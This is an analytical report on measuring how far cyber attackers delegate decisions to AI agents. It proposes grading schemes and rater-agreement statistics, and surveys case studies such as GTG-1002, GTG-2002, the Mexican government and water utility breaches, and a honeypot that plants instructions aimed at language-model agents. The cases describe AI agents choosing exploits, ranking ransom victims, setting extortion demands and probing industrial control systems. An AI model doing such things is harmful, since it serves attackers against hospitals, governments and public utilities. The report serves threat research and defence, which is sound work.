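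Suppose an attacker tells a lead agent to get a particular company's customer records. The lead agent decides to go in through a supplier and assigns the job to a second agent, which picks the commands. Purpose and target are graded 0 because the human chose them, and method and step are graded 1 because the agents did. The step grade is 1 even though the second agent was following orders, because those orders came from the lead agent and not from a human.

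Treating the agents as one also prevents double counting. If the lead agent tells ten others to try the same route, that is one decision about method, carried out by ten agents. It is ten decisions if each agent weighs its own options and happens to pick that route. Telling these cases apart requires a log of where the choice was made, which is harder to get when the agents belong to different systems and parts of the record are missing. A separate tally of which agent decided what can still help defenders choose which one to cut off first.

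### Agreement between raters

A measure that relies on judgement is useful only if two raters get similar results from the same log. They can disagree about whether something was a decision, which class it belongs to, and what grade it deserves. It helps to resolve these disagreements in order, so that the raters agree on a list of decisions before either starts grading.

Written rules for mixed cases also help. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), two researchers went line by line through conversations between people and a chatbot called Day, marking whether the human, the AI or both together had shaped what happened. They first worked through six transcripts to see what kinds of evidence came up. Under one of their rules, they credited only the AI if a person merely acknowledged Day's suggestion, but credited both if the person acted on it, for example by visiting a place Day had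 recommended. Raters of attacks need similar rules, such as how quick an approval must be to count as unread.

The categories must also be easy to understand. Wu and colleagues planned to ask developers about autonomy using the five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Testers of the questionnaire found the roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. Trained raters can handle more complex categories than survey respondents can, but the finding is still a reason to keep to four grades and give examples of each.

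Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading here, because almost every step gets the same grade. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each give 98 percent of the steps a grade of 1 and the rest a grade of 0. They would agree on about 96 percent of the steps even if they assigned grades at random in those proportions. If they actually agree on 97 percent, kappa is only about 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raters should therefore report their agreement for each grade separately, because a high figure for all 1,000 decisions could hide constant disagreement about the 20 that matter most.

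The two raters don't both need to grade everything. With 900 steps, a random sample of 100 would usually give a ratio within about three percentage points of the true one. That leaves time for both raters to grade every decision about purpose, target, commitment and method, of which there are another 100 in the worked example. Where they still disagree after comparing notes, the investigator can calculate the profile once with the lower grade and once with the higher, and publish both results.

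## What logs can and cannot show

Raters can grade only recorded decisions, so they can agree perfectly about a log and still be wrong about the attack. The records are usually scattered. The company that runs the model has the prompts and replies, the victim has traces of what happened on its machines, and the attacker's computer may have most of the rest.

### Who holds which record

A model's provider sees what the operator or the operator's harness sends to the model and what the model sends back, including its requests to use tools. If the operator uses the provider's own harness, the provider may also see whether the operator approved or interrupted an action. These records are good evidence of methods and steps, but weaker evidence of purpose, because an attacker can lie to the model, and of targets, because the attacker may have picked the victim before starting the harness.

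A victim's logs record commands, logins, opened files and network connections. They can show that an intruder took a customer database and how the intruder reached it, but they seldom show who chose to take it. Hugging Face's log, for example, did not reveal whose agents had broken in.

The attacker's machine can hold both the attacker's prompts and the agent's responses. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, explains that coding agents log prompts on the computers where they run. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* also lists session histories, tool calls, generated scripts and downloaded files.

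The research group OALABS obtained a record of this kind in 2026. An attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was running the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on it. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the directory contained evidence of at least 14 breaches and more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the prompts, the tools used and the models' written reasoning.

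Those logs let an analyst grade decisions that no victim could have seen. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the attacker often typed only vague prompts and let Claude "fill in the gaps". This suggests a grade of 1 for many choices of method. In one session he asked Claude to estimate what ransom the stolen data might bring, and Claude ranked the companies by projected amount. If he then chose whom to extort from that list, that choice gets a grade of 1/3.

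Defenders can also set up decoy machines, or *honeypots*, to attract intruders and record what they do. The four kinds of record compare roughly as follows:

| Record | Purpose | Target | Commitment | Method and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's log | What the operator told the model, which may be false | Visible if he named the victim or asked for suggestions | Visible if the agent proposed or took the step | Good |
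| Victim's traces | Guesswork from what the intruder took | One victim, and not who chose it | The act and its time, but not who approved it | Commands that reached the victim, but not who chose them |
| Attacker's server | Best available | Good if it holds prompts and lists of victims | Good | Good |
| Decoy | Almost nothing | Whether the attacker takes whatever he finds | Whether he takes bait, such as fake backups | Every command on the decoy, with its timing |

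Even an attacker's server has no record of choices the attacker made in his head, in a phone call or on another computer.

### The Mexican government breach

Gambit Security, a firm founded in 2024, recovered material from an attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government organisations. The campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. According to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit published its full technical report on 10 April. An unsigned summary of the findings, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, gives these counts:

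- 1,088 logged prompts
- 5,317 commands that AI executed
- 34 sessions on victims' live systems
- about 75 percent of remote command activity carried out by Claude Code

If all the prompts and commands belong to the 34 sessions, the attacker typed an average of 32 prompts per session and the AI ran an average of 156 commands per session (5,317 / 34). The AI ran an average of 4.9 commands per prompt (5,317 / 1,088).

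Neither figure is an autonomy ratio, because neither counts decisions. If an operator tells an agent to try one password on five named servers and it runs five commands, it has mostly followed orders. If he tells it to find a way in and it runs five commands, it has chosen the method as well as the steps. Both cases score 5. Commands per session is a worse measure, because it also depends on how often the operator closes the program. If he had split every session in two, the figure would have halved to 78 with no change in who decided what.

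The 4.9 figure is about half the average for ordinary Claude Code users. The two counts may not include the same kinds of action, but even if they do, the difference probably doesn't mean that the attacker supervised his agent twice as closely as a programmer does.

The 75 percent is a work share that covers only remote commands. If the 5,317 commands make up that 75 percent, there were about 7,090 remote commands in total, and about 1,770 came from somewhere else. The attacker probably ran some of these himself, since Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that he combined manual techniques with AI. The AI's share of all actions again depends on what counts as human work. If only the prompts count, the share is 83 percent, which happens to fall within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002. If the other 1,770 commands also count,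 it is 65 percent.

The exchanges between the AI and the attacker are more informative. Thomson Reuters quotes Gambit as calling the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation". The attacker's program sent data from 305 servers to GPT-4.1 and produced 2,597 reports. In Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, says the reports showed the operator "exactly which internal targets to attack next and what credentials to use". These were proposals about method, so each choice the attacker made from them would normally be graded 1/3. But the program produced about 50 reports a day for seven weeks, and the attacker may have followed some without reading them, which would raise the grade for those choices to 1.

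One of the victims was a municipal water utility. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found that Claude had "independently identified" the importance of the systems that control the utility's equipment and had looked for a route to them from the office network. This is the most serious decision in the published material, and its grade depends on the preceding prompt. If the attacker asked Claude to look for anything valuable, he knew it would have to choose, so the grade is 1. If he asked only for billing records, Claude changed the operation's purpose in a way he did not foresee, and the decision gets no grade.

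*Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), by a second firm, Oasis Security, gives the AI a smaller role. It is based on files from a server the attacker controlled, including his conversations with Claude in Spanish. It reports that he directed Claude to analyse scan results, and that Claude wrote scripts and organised the stolen passwords. When a person runs a script that Claude wrote, an analyst can attribute the command to either of them, which may explain part of the difference between the firms' accounts. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the same server in a timeline of related activity that continues to June 2026, so Gambit's counts may cover only part of what the attacker did.

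Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) treats the harm as real despite the denials, though an AI wrote that assessment. The dispute is about whether the attacker got in and what he stole, so it would affect any grade for commitment more than it would affect the count of prompts in his files.

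### Proxies from ordinary use

Without a list of decisions, investigators have to rely on indirect signs of delegation. Anthropic tested several of these signs on legitimate users in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, and some could reveal more about an attack than others.

*Turn length* is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops. At the 99.9th percentile, it nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. But turns get shorter when a model works faster or splits a job among several copies of itself, even if the user has delegated just as much. In an attack, a slow network scan could also make a turn longer without the agent making any more decisions.

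Automatic approval is better evidence of delegation, but mainly of individual steps, because an operator who lets every command run may still have chosen the victim and the attack route. The measure also depends on the product's default settings. During the study, Claude Code required approval for each action unless users changed the setting. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so the share of sessions without manual approval could rise sharply even if nobody deliberately delegated more.

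An interruption proves that somebody was watching, which supports a grade of 2/3 for the decisions they let pass. The reason for the interruption also matters. Among 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. They changed the requirements, the kind of interruption most likely to involve purpose, in only 5 percent. A lack of interruptions proves much less. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have delegated more, or Claude may have needed less correcting.

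Claude's own pauses are closer to a record of decisions. In 35 percent of them, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation. If an attacker's log contained similar pauses, an investigator could judge from each reply how much of the decision the attacker left to the agent.

Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from its other customers for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A call scored low for autonomy if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it seemed to be working independently. The autonomy score is the study's closest measure to a grade of the agent's decisions, but Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and treats the scores only as a way to compare actions, so an 8 does not mean an autonomy ratio of 0.8. The scores also combine the decision classes, so an agent that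 picks its own victims could get the same score as one that picks only its own commands.

One group of calls, in which agents built hidden ways to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many of its riskiest cases were security tests, which look the same as crimes in a single tool call. Claude classified 73 percent of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way. When researchers checked its labels by hand, they found that it had sometimes labelled a human as present when there was none, but was nearly always right when it labelled a human as absent, so 73 percent is probably an upper limit.

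### Why requests do not add up to sessions

Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session because it makes the product. Many customers reach its models through an *API*, which lets their own software send requests. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of those requests belong together, so the study scored each tool call on its own.

It can be hard for a provider to tell which requests belong to the same operation. In a typical API, the model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the customer's harness sends as much of the conversation as the model needs. If the harness always sent the full conversation, the provider could link requests by their shared beginnings. But it may shorten the history, replace it with a summary or start a fresh conversation for each part of a job. Access keys don't reliably link requests either, because many unrelated agents may share one key and one attacker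 may use several.

Suppose an operator tells a lead agent to steal customer records from three companies, and the lead agent passes parts of the job to ten other agents. The provider receives 11 conversations, and the operator's words appear in only one. In the others, the lead agent's instructions may appear where a user's words normally go, so an analyst could mistake them for human orders and calculate autonomy ratios that are too low. An analyst who realised that software had written them, but never found the operator's conversation, could wrongly conclude that no human had chosen the companies.

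Sampling single calls also over-represents active agents. An agent that makes 1,000 tool calls is 100 times as likely to supply any given call in the sample as one that makes ten. GTG-1002's system made thousands of requests, so it would dominate such a sample even if hundreds of less active attackers kept closer control of their agents.

### What victims can see

In November 2026, Unit 42 researchers Dekel and Fakterman published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, which describes what agents leave behind on victims' systems. They tracked attackers who used agents in intrusions across several platforms. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that they found more than ten such campaigns between July and September. Each began with a web shell on a vulnerable web application, and the attacker then handed control to an agent. The median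 gap between commands was 23.9 seconds under human control and 1.4 seconds under the agent's control.

A gap of 1.4 seconds is too short for a person to approve or veto a command, so if an agent was choosing the commands, those steps get a grade of 1 rather than 2/3. As with GTG-1002, the timing alone can't rule out a script, but Unit 42 found other signs of a model. In every campaign, the commands came with similarly formatted section headings and unusually wordy comments. In more than half, the scripts contained notes explaining the reasoning behind each step. A person could still have asked a model for such a script beforehand and run it himself.

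Adaptation is stronger evidence that the agent made choices during the attack. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways of gaining higher permissions, moving to the next as each failed. It also built a program on the victim's machine when ready-made versions did not work. A script could have made the five attempts from a fixed list, but it could have built the program only if its author had foreseen that the ready-made versions would fail.

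Long pauses between an agent's commands may reveal more about the human operator than fast bursts do. One agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* gives the rate as one command every 1.4 seconds. Both numbers can be right if 1.4 seconds is the median gap, because a median doesn't reflect how long the longest gaps are. At 1.4 seconds each, 800 commands would take about 19 minutes. Repeated commands would fill some of the other two hours, and the rest could include slow programs, the model's own processing, or an operator reading results and deciding what to do next. Investigators should look at what changed after each long pause, since a new objective suggests a human decision.

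Victims' traces are weakest as evidence of who chose an attack's goals and who decided to pursue them. Dekel and Fakterman saw agents "independently making decisions that previously required the cognitive input of a human attacker". Faisal, however, describes humans setting the objectives and making strategic choices, such as going after a payment system. In an attack on an American hospitality and gaming company, the agent listed the company's cloud storage and immediately went for payment and financial data. The company's logs would look the same whether the operator had asked for payment data or the agent had judged it valuable.

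Attackers sometimes say how they used AI. In Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, an extortionist said during ransom negotiations that he had used frontier AI models and a purpose-built framework of agents. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the intrusion took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed around two weeks. The speed makes his claim believable, but an extortionist has an interest in seeming formidable, and the claim does not show which decisions he made himself.

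### What decoys can add

Because defenders control a decoy completely, they can test whoever attacks it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research modified a decoy login server so that its responses contained instructions addressed to a language model. An agent might obey these instructions, while an ordinary script would ignore them. A human might also follow the instructions, so they measured response times, since a language model can usually read and reply faster than a person.

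In about three months the decoy received 8,130,731 attempted attacks, and the researchers identified eight of them, about one in a million, as possibly the work of AI agents. That rate is too old to show how common such agents are now. It was also probably an undercount, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like a script.

The method distinguishes an agent from a script or a person, which is often hard to do with confidence from victims' logs. It doesn't measure delegation, because an agent that answers within a second might belong to an operator who chose every address on its list or to one who told it to attack anything it could find. Decoys also attract mostly indiscriminate attackers, since a group like GTG-1002 that chooses specific victims has little reason to visit one.

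A decoy could still provide evidence about commitment. Defenders could use it to offer intruders a step that is hard to undo, such as deleting fake backups, and time the response. If agents always paused for minutes before deleting the backups but not before other commands, their operators would probably be approving that step. If they deleted the backups without pausing, nobody could have been approving the deletion at the time, though the operator might have ordered it in advance.

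### Stolen accounts and mixed models

A provider's records may show the wrong person as the user. The copy of Claude in the OALABS case first belonged to a software developer, who used it to design websites. An attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole server to his own machine two weeks later. The recovered archive therefore contained sessions from both users, and the researchers had to put them in chronological order to tell the users apart. An analyst who attributed the whole archive to the attacker would have counted the developer's web design decisions as part of the attack. The problem may be common, since stolen access to AI services is valuable to criminals. Unit 42 warns that it can leave victims with millions of dollars in charges.

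When an attacker uses models from several providers, no single provider can see how one model influenced another. In the Mexican case, OpenAI could see GPT-4.1 recommend a server, and Anthropic could see the attacker tell Claude to enter it. In Anthropic's log alone, the order would look like the attacker's own idea and get a grade of 0. An analyst with both logs could see that GPT-4.1 had proposed it and change the grade to 1/3.

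Another operation that Unit 42 investigated used even more tools. IT Brew reports that it relied on an agent called Hermes and the Chinese model DeepSeek, used Claude Code to test connections, and showed signs of Codex and Qwen Code. The attacker tried more than 460 targets using both autonomous and manual methods, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successful break-ins. Anthropic's records of the connection tests would have given a poor picture of the whole operation.

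If the attacker runs a model on his own hardware, no provider has a log of its use. Some of the models behind exploit_agent ran this way. In such cases, an investigator can find the prompts only on the attacker's machine, and the attacker can delete them or never save them.

### Bounds for missing decisions

Missing records do not make measurement impossible, because an analyst can work out the highest and lowest values the autonomy ratio could have. Let *s* be the share of decisions in a class that the analyst can see, and *r* the ratio among those. If humans made all the unseen decisions, the true ratio *a* is *s* × *r*. If the agent made them all, it is higher by the whole unseen share. So

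*sr* ≤ *a* ≤ *sr* + (1 − *s*)

If 60 percent of decisions are visible and the ratio among them is 0.9, the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the upper bound is 0.54 + 0.4 = 0.94. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of missing decisions. Reporting only the 0.9 would hide most of that uncertainty.

When the operator is an attacker, the decisions missing from a log often differ from the visible ones. In the worked example of 1,000 decisions, the operator named four victims himself and picked six from the agent's suggestions, for a true ratio of 0.20. Suppose he had chosen the four before opening the program, so that the provider saw only the six. The visible ratio would be 0.33, and the bounds would be 0.20 and 0.60. The true ratio equals the lower bound because the operator made all the missing decisions himself. Analysts should therefore calculate bounds separately for each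 class of decision, since a log may contain nearly every step but hardly any choices of target.

Other evidence can narrow the range. If an investigator has good reason to think that the agent's ratio among the unseen 40 percent was at least 0.5, the lower bound in the first example rises from 0.54 to 0.74. The investigator should state the reason next to the result, so that readers who reject it can use the wider range.

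Two overlapping records can help estimate what share of commands a log is missing. Suppose a provider's log contains 400 commands and the victims' logs contain 300, of which 240 appear in both. The provider has then recorded 80 percent of the commands the victims saw. If it also recorded 80 percent of the commands the victims did not see, there were 400 / 0.8, or 500, commands in total. The true number is higher if some commands tended to be missing from both records. Commands the operator typed manually on a poorly monitored machine, for example, might appear in neither. The method only estimates the number of commands, so an analyst still has to judge how many involved decisions.

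### Which attacks become public

Published cases are not a random sample of attacks. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco Talos studied prompt histories and other material that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Google's discovery of exploit_agent also depended on an exposed server. In the Hermes operation, according to the security vendor ShieldCortex, the agent itself made the mistake of starting a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 see all its tools.

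Careless attackers are therefore easier to study, and they may also delegate more. An unsupervised agent has more chances to publish its own files. Suppose 100 attackers delegate heavily and 100 delegate lightly. If 20 percent of the heavy delegators expose their logs but only 5 percent of the light delegators do, researchers will find 20 heavy delegators and five light ones. They would conclude that 80 percent of attackers delegate heavily, when the true figure is 50 percent.

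The published cases could also underrepresent heavy delegation, because a skilled group that runs its own models and protects its servers might delegate nearly everything and never appear in a report. These cases are good evidence that certain kinds of delegation occur, but they can't show how common each kind is.

### The fields an investigator would need

A log good enough to produce a delegation profile would need the following fields for each decision or action:

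| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of each instruction: a person, another agent or a rule | Keeps a lead agent's orders from looking like human ones |
| Account, access key and device | Helps reveal stolen access |
| Session number, and the number of the session that started it | Joins requests and traces hand-offs between agents |
| Model and version | Separates the parts that different models played |
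| Full instructions, including the harness's rules at the time | Shows the stated purpose, permitted targets and choices settled in advance |
| Options the agent proposed, and the one selected | Separates a grade of 0 from 1/3 |
| Type of approval: human, automatic or none | Keeps automatic checks from counting as human decisions |
| Times when a proposal appeared, the answer came and the action ran | Shows whether anyone could have read the proposal or vetoed the action |
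| Vetoes, interruptions and changes | Shows whether the operator's control was real |
| Each command, its result and the machine it reached | Lets investigators match the log with the victim's traces |
| A marker wherever entries are missing | Supplies the missing share for the bounds |

Coding agents already save much of this information, including prompts and tool calls, and Claude Code supports OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The source of each instruction is harder to record, because a harness can send an agent's message as if a person had written it. Attackers can also edit any log on their own machines. If the provider kept a *cryptographic hash* of each entry, a short code that changes whenever the text does, investigators could at least tell which entries an attacker had altered.

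## Which decisions attackers hand over first

If attackers delegate the way military doctrine recommends, they will hand over steps first, then methods, then target and commitment in either order, and purpose last. The published cases allow only a rough test of this order, because investigators usually describe who did what without releasing the log.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

The largest collection of evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 574 (69 percent) had used AI to develop capabilities, usually malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it for *lateral movement*,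 going from one machine to another inside a network.

These figures measure the use of AI for a technique, which can involve delegating many decisions or few. An attacker who tells Claude which server to enter and which password to use has used AI for lateral movement. An attacker who tells it to go wherever it finds something worth taking has also done so, but has delegated far more. The figures therefore don't establish that attackers let AI prepare an attack but make the decisions themselves once they are inside. Guru and colleagues lean towards that reading when they write that attackers are much less likely to use models for "real-time, adaptive decision-making" in a network they have entered.

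The study also counts accounts that had AI write code for a technique, whether or not an agent ever ran that code. For example, it counts 30.3 percent of the accounts under "process injection", which means hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program. Their owners had used AI to write code that does this, but someone still had to decide where and when to run it.

A single stage of an attack can involve several classes of decision. Preparing an attack includes choosing the victim as well as writing code, and moving through a network includes both risky commitments and trivial commands. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that selects its own targets or runs one stage after another by itself. The counts therefore cannot include the decisions that would best test the predicted order.

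The 6.5 percent is also a share of all 832 accounts, including any whose users never got into a network. The low percentage therefore need not mean that attackers were reluctant to use AI to move between machines. If, hypothetically, the users of only 100 accounts had got far enough to do this, more than half of them would have used AI for it.

Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number that Anthropic had investigated and banned, keeping only those with enough detail to match to the catalogue. The sample is therefore not random, and it excludes attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who used only other companies' models. Four in five of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, so the sample consists largely of people who already used an agent.

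Attackers' use of AI shifted somewhat towards live operations between the first and second halves of the year. Cases of account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a network) rose 8.9 percent and automated data theft rose 6.2 percent, while capability development fell 12 percent and phishing fell 8.6 percent. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher grew from 33 to 56 percent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that attackers are increasingly using AI deeper in the attack.

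This is moderate evidence at best. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle", found that attackers still used AI mostly in the early stages throughout the year, and accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk ratings. An agent working in a live network has more chances to choose a method than one writing code for somebody else to run, so we would expect this shift if attackers were starting to delegate methods. However, it could also occur if they were dictating more commands.

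The study's account of a single operation, GTG-1002, is more informative. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, so its technique count did not show how unusual it was. It stood out because Claude changed its approach when it met systems nobody had anticipated, while a human directed the final download of the data. In that campaign at least, the humans let Claude decide how to carry out the work but kept a decision about whether to go ahead.

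### Five operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they probably involve more delegation than ordinary attacks.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, they altered, rebuilt and retested it until no product detected it. The humans mainly intervened to edit the "skills", reusable instruction files that drove these workflows.

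Editing a skill, like rewriting a standing order, takes little work but has a large effect. The group let AI choose how to rebuild each piece of malware but kept control of the process. According to Anthropic, a human also made each targeting decision. AI helped build lists of phishing targets, however, so some of those decisions may deserve a grade of 1/3 instead of 0.

Scheduled jobs also renewed GTG-20006's stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involved. If the operators had chosen the accounts and set the schedule beforehand, the jobs were automation rather than delegated commitment, because the operators had made the decision themselves.

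GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates. The group used what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent split the work of exploring networks among many others running at once. A separate set of agents searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, tested possible flaws on copies in the group's own lab, and kept running while the humans were away. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen more agents collected public material, such as US military contract postings, on a schedule.

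The humans spent most of their time developing the system and reading what it produced, but they took part when the work led to an intrusion. The choice of target is harder to grade. People chose the industries to scan, and organisations were then added to each new round based on what the agents had found in the previous one. Anthropic does not explain who made the final choice of which listed organisations to attack.

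Anthropic's account of commitment is also unclear. The group worked hands-on only against victims in China, yet it also took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Agents may have taken those records with nobody at the keyboard, or Anthropic may mean something narrower by "hands-on".

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The criminals often gave an agent a general goal, such as using a stolen password or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agent examined the system, wrote and ran scripts, reported back and carried on until it had finished. The criminals often did not understand the systems they had broken into and left the specifics to the agent.

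One of these criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. He may have chosen only the provider, since that breach exposed the other victims. Another criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The victims were the companies whose keys turned up, but the search followed a fixed rule, so the agent did not necessarily choose them.

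In a fourth operation, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. He hoped to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never did. He chose the targets and wrote a file for each one describing what the agents should attack. One of his systems then looked for flaws in a target's web applications and exploited them without supervision, so he had delegated the decision to break in.

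In the fifth case, which Google reported in September 2026, an attacker stole thousands of login details in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a set of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. Prepared playbooks guided the scanning and the theft. The agents fixed faults and changed network addresses without an operator.

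A playbook can specify most of the attack methods in advance, so the attacker may have delegated less than the speed suggests. In a passage of its report that Gizmodo quotes, Google distinguishes the new systems from scripted automation by their ability to make "dynamic decisions". An agent makes such a decision when it works out why a scan has failed, but not when it follows the next line of a playbook. Google's analysts would need to publish the prompt and the playbooks before anyone could tell how often the agent did each.

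There is too little evidence to calculate ratios. In the table below, "low" means humans seem to have made most of the decisions in a class, "high" means they seem to have left most to agents, and "mixed" means the evidence conflicts.

| Operation | Purpose | Target | Commitment | Method | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Low | Low | Unknown | High for malware, unknown for intrusions | High |
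| GTG-10007 | Low | Mixed | Unknown | High | High |
| GTG-50014 | Low | Mixed | Mixed | High | High |
| GTG-50020 | Low | Low | High | Mixed | High |
| Six-hour theft | Low | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed | High |

Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from its own cases, writing that humans "retained the decisions that matter most to them". It lists these as choosing targets, deciding how to make money from the results, and reviewing what the agents found.

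### Ransom demands and a water utility

An earlier case fits that conclusion less well. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it. Claude helped him break in, but it also decided which data to take and studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

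Choosing which data to steal and how much ransom to demand are consequential decisions. The amount is part of what counts as a successful attack, and a demand is hard to take back once the victim has read it. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that Claude "was allowed to make both tactical and strategic decisions". The word "allowed" implies that a human knew about these decisions and left them to the agent.

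Even so, the attacker may have kept more of the decisions than that phrase implies. He gave Claude a guide file with his preferred techniques and rules for prioritising targets. For some victims, Claude wrote a "profit plan" that compared ways to make money, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling its data or threatening individual donors, and recommended one. Those decisions get a grade of 1/3 if he read the plans and picked an option, or 1 if he sent whatever Claude drafted. Anthropic published simulated examples of the plans and ransom notes, which show the kind of advice Claude gave but not how he responded to it.

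The GTG-2002 case is consistent with the predicted order, since nothing suggests that the attacker typed the commands himself while Claude set the price. But it contradicts the stronger claim that attackers keep every decision above method for themselves. So do the OALABS logs, in which the attacker asked Claude to rank his victims by the ransom they might bring.

Anthropic reported GTG-2002 three months before GTG-1002, yet GTG-2002 had delegated more of the serious decisions. GTG-1002's operators approved what to take. This order doesn't fit well with another common assumption, that attackers delegate small decisions first and more serious ones as models improve.

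The second difficult case is the attack on the Mexican water utility, which serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items from the attack, mostly AI-written scripts. The attacker had told Claude to gather intelligence across the utility's office network. Claude found a server linking that network to the industrial equipment and recognised its importance without any background on such systems. After two rounds of automated password guessing failed, the attacker moved on to stealing other data.

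According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems. But he had given it a broad search, so its judgement that one server mattered was a delegated choice of method. Trying to get into that server was a more serious decision, one about commitment, because it might have led to control of a city's water.

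The two accounts describe that decision differently. In SecurityWeek's account, Claude "recommended" the server as a priority and suggested how to attack it. This sounds like a proposal that the attacker accepted, which would get a grade of 1/3. Dragos reports that Claude did the research, prepared the password lists and carried out the attempts, but doesn't mention an approval. If Claude went ahead without approval, the decision gets a grade of 1, or no grade if the attacker had not foreseen such an attempt.

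The case matters for the predicted order, although its grade is in doubt, because an attacker can keep the purpose and the choice of victim while an agent steers the operation towards something far more dangerous than he intended. Dragos cautions against reading too much into the case, as its investigators have not seen AI attack industrial systems autonomously.

### Which parts of the order hold

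The best-supported finding is that attackers delegate steps first. Agents chose most of the individual commands in all five operations from 2026, and nobody has published a case in which a person typed the commands while an agent picked the victims. The evidence for this finding is also of the strongest kind, because investigators can tell who chose a command from prompts, tool calls or timings.

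Good evidence suggests that attackers hand over the choice of method next, though there are exceptions. GTG-50014's operators let the agent choose its route through each system, and GTG-10007's agents formed and tested their own ideas about flaws. In the six-hour theft, however, the attacker seems to have written down much of the method beforehand. GTG-50020's software also came with a set of attacks to try, so he may have delegated more of the decision to break in than of the choice of method. An attacker who already has a working method has little reason to let an agent look for another.

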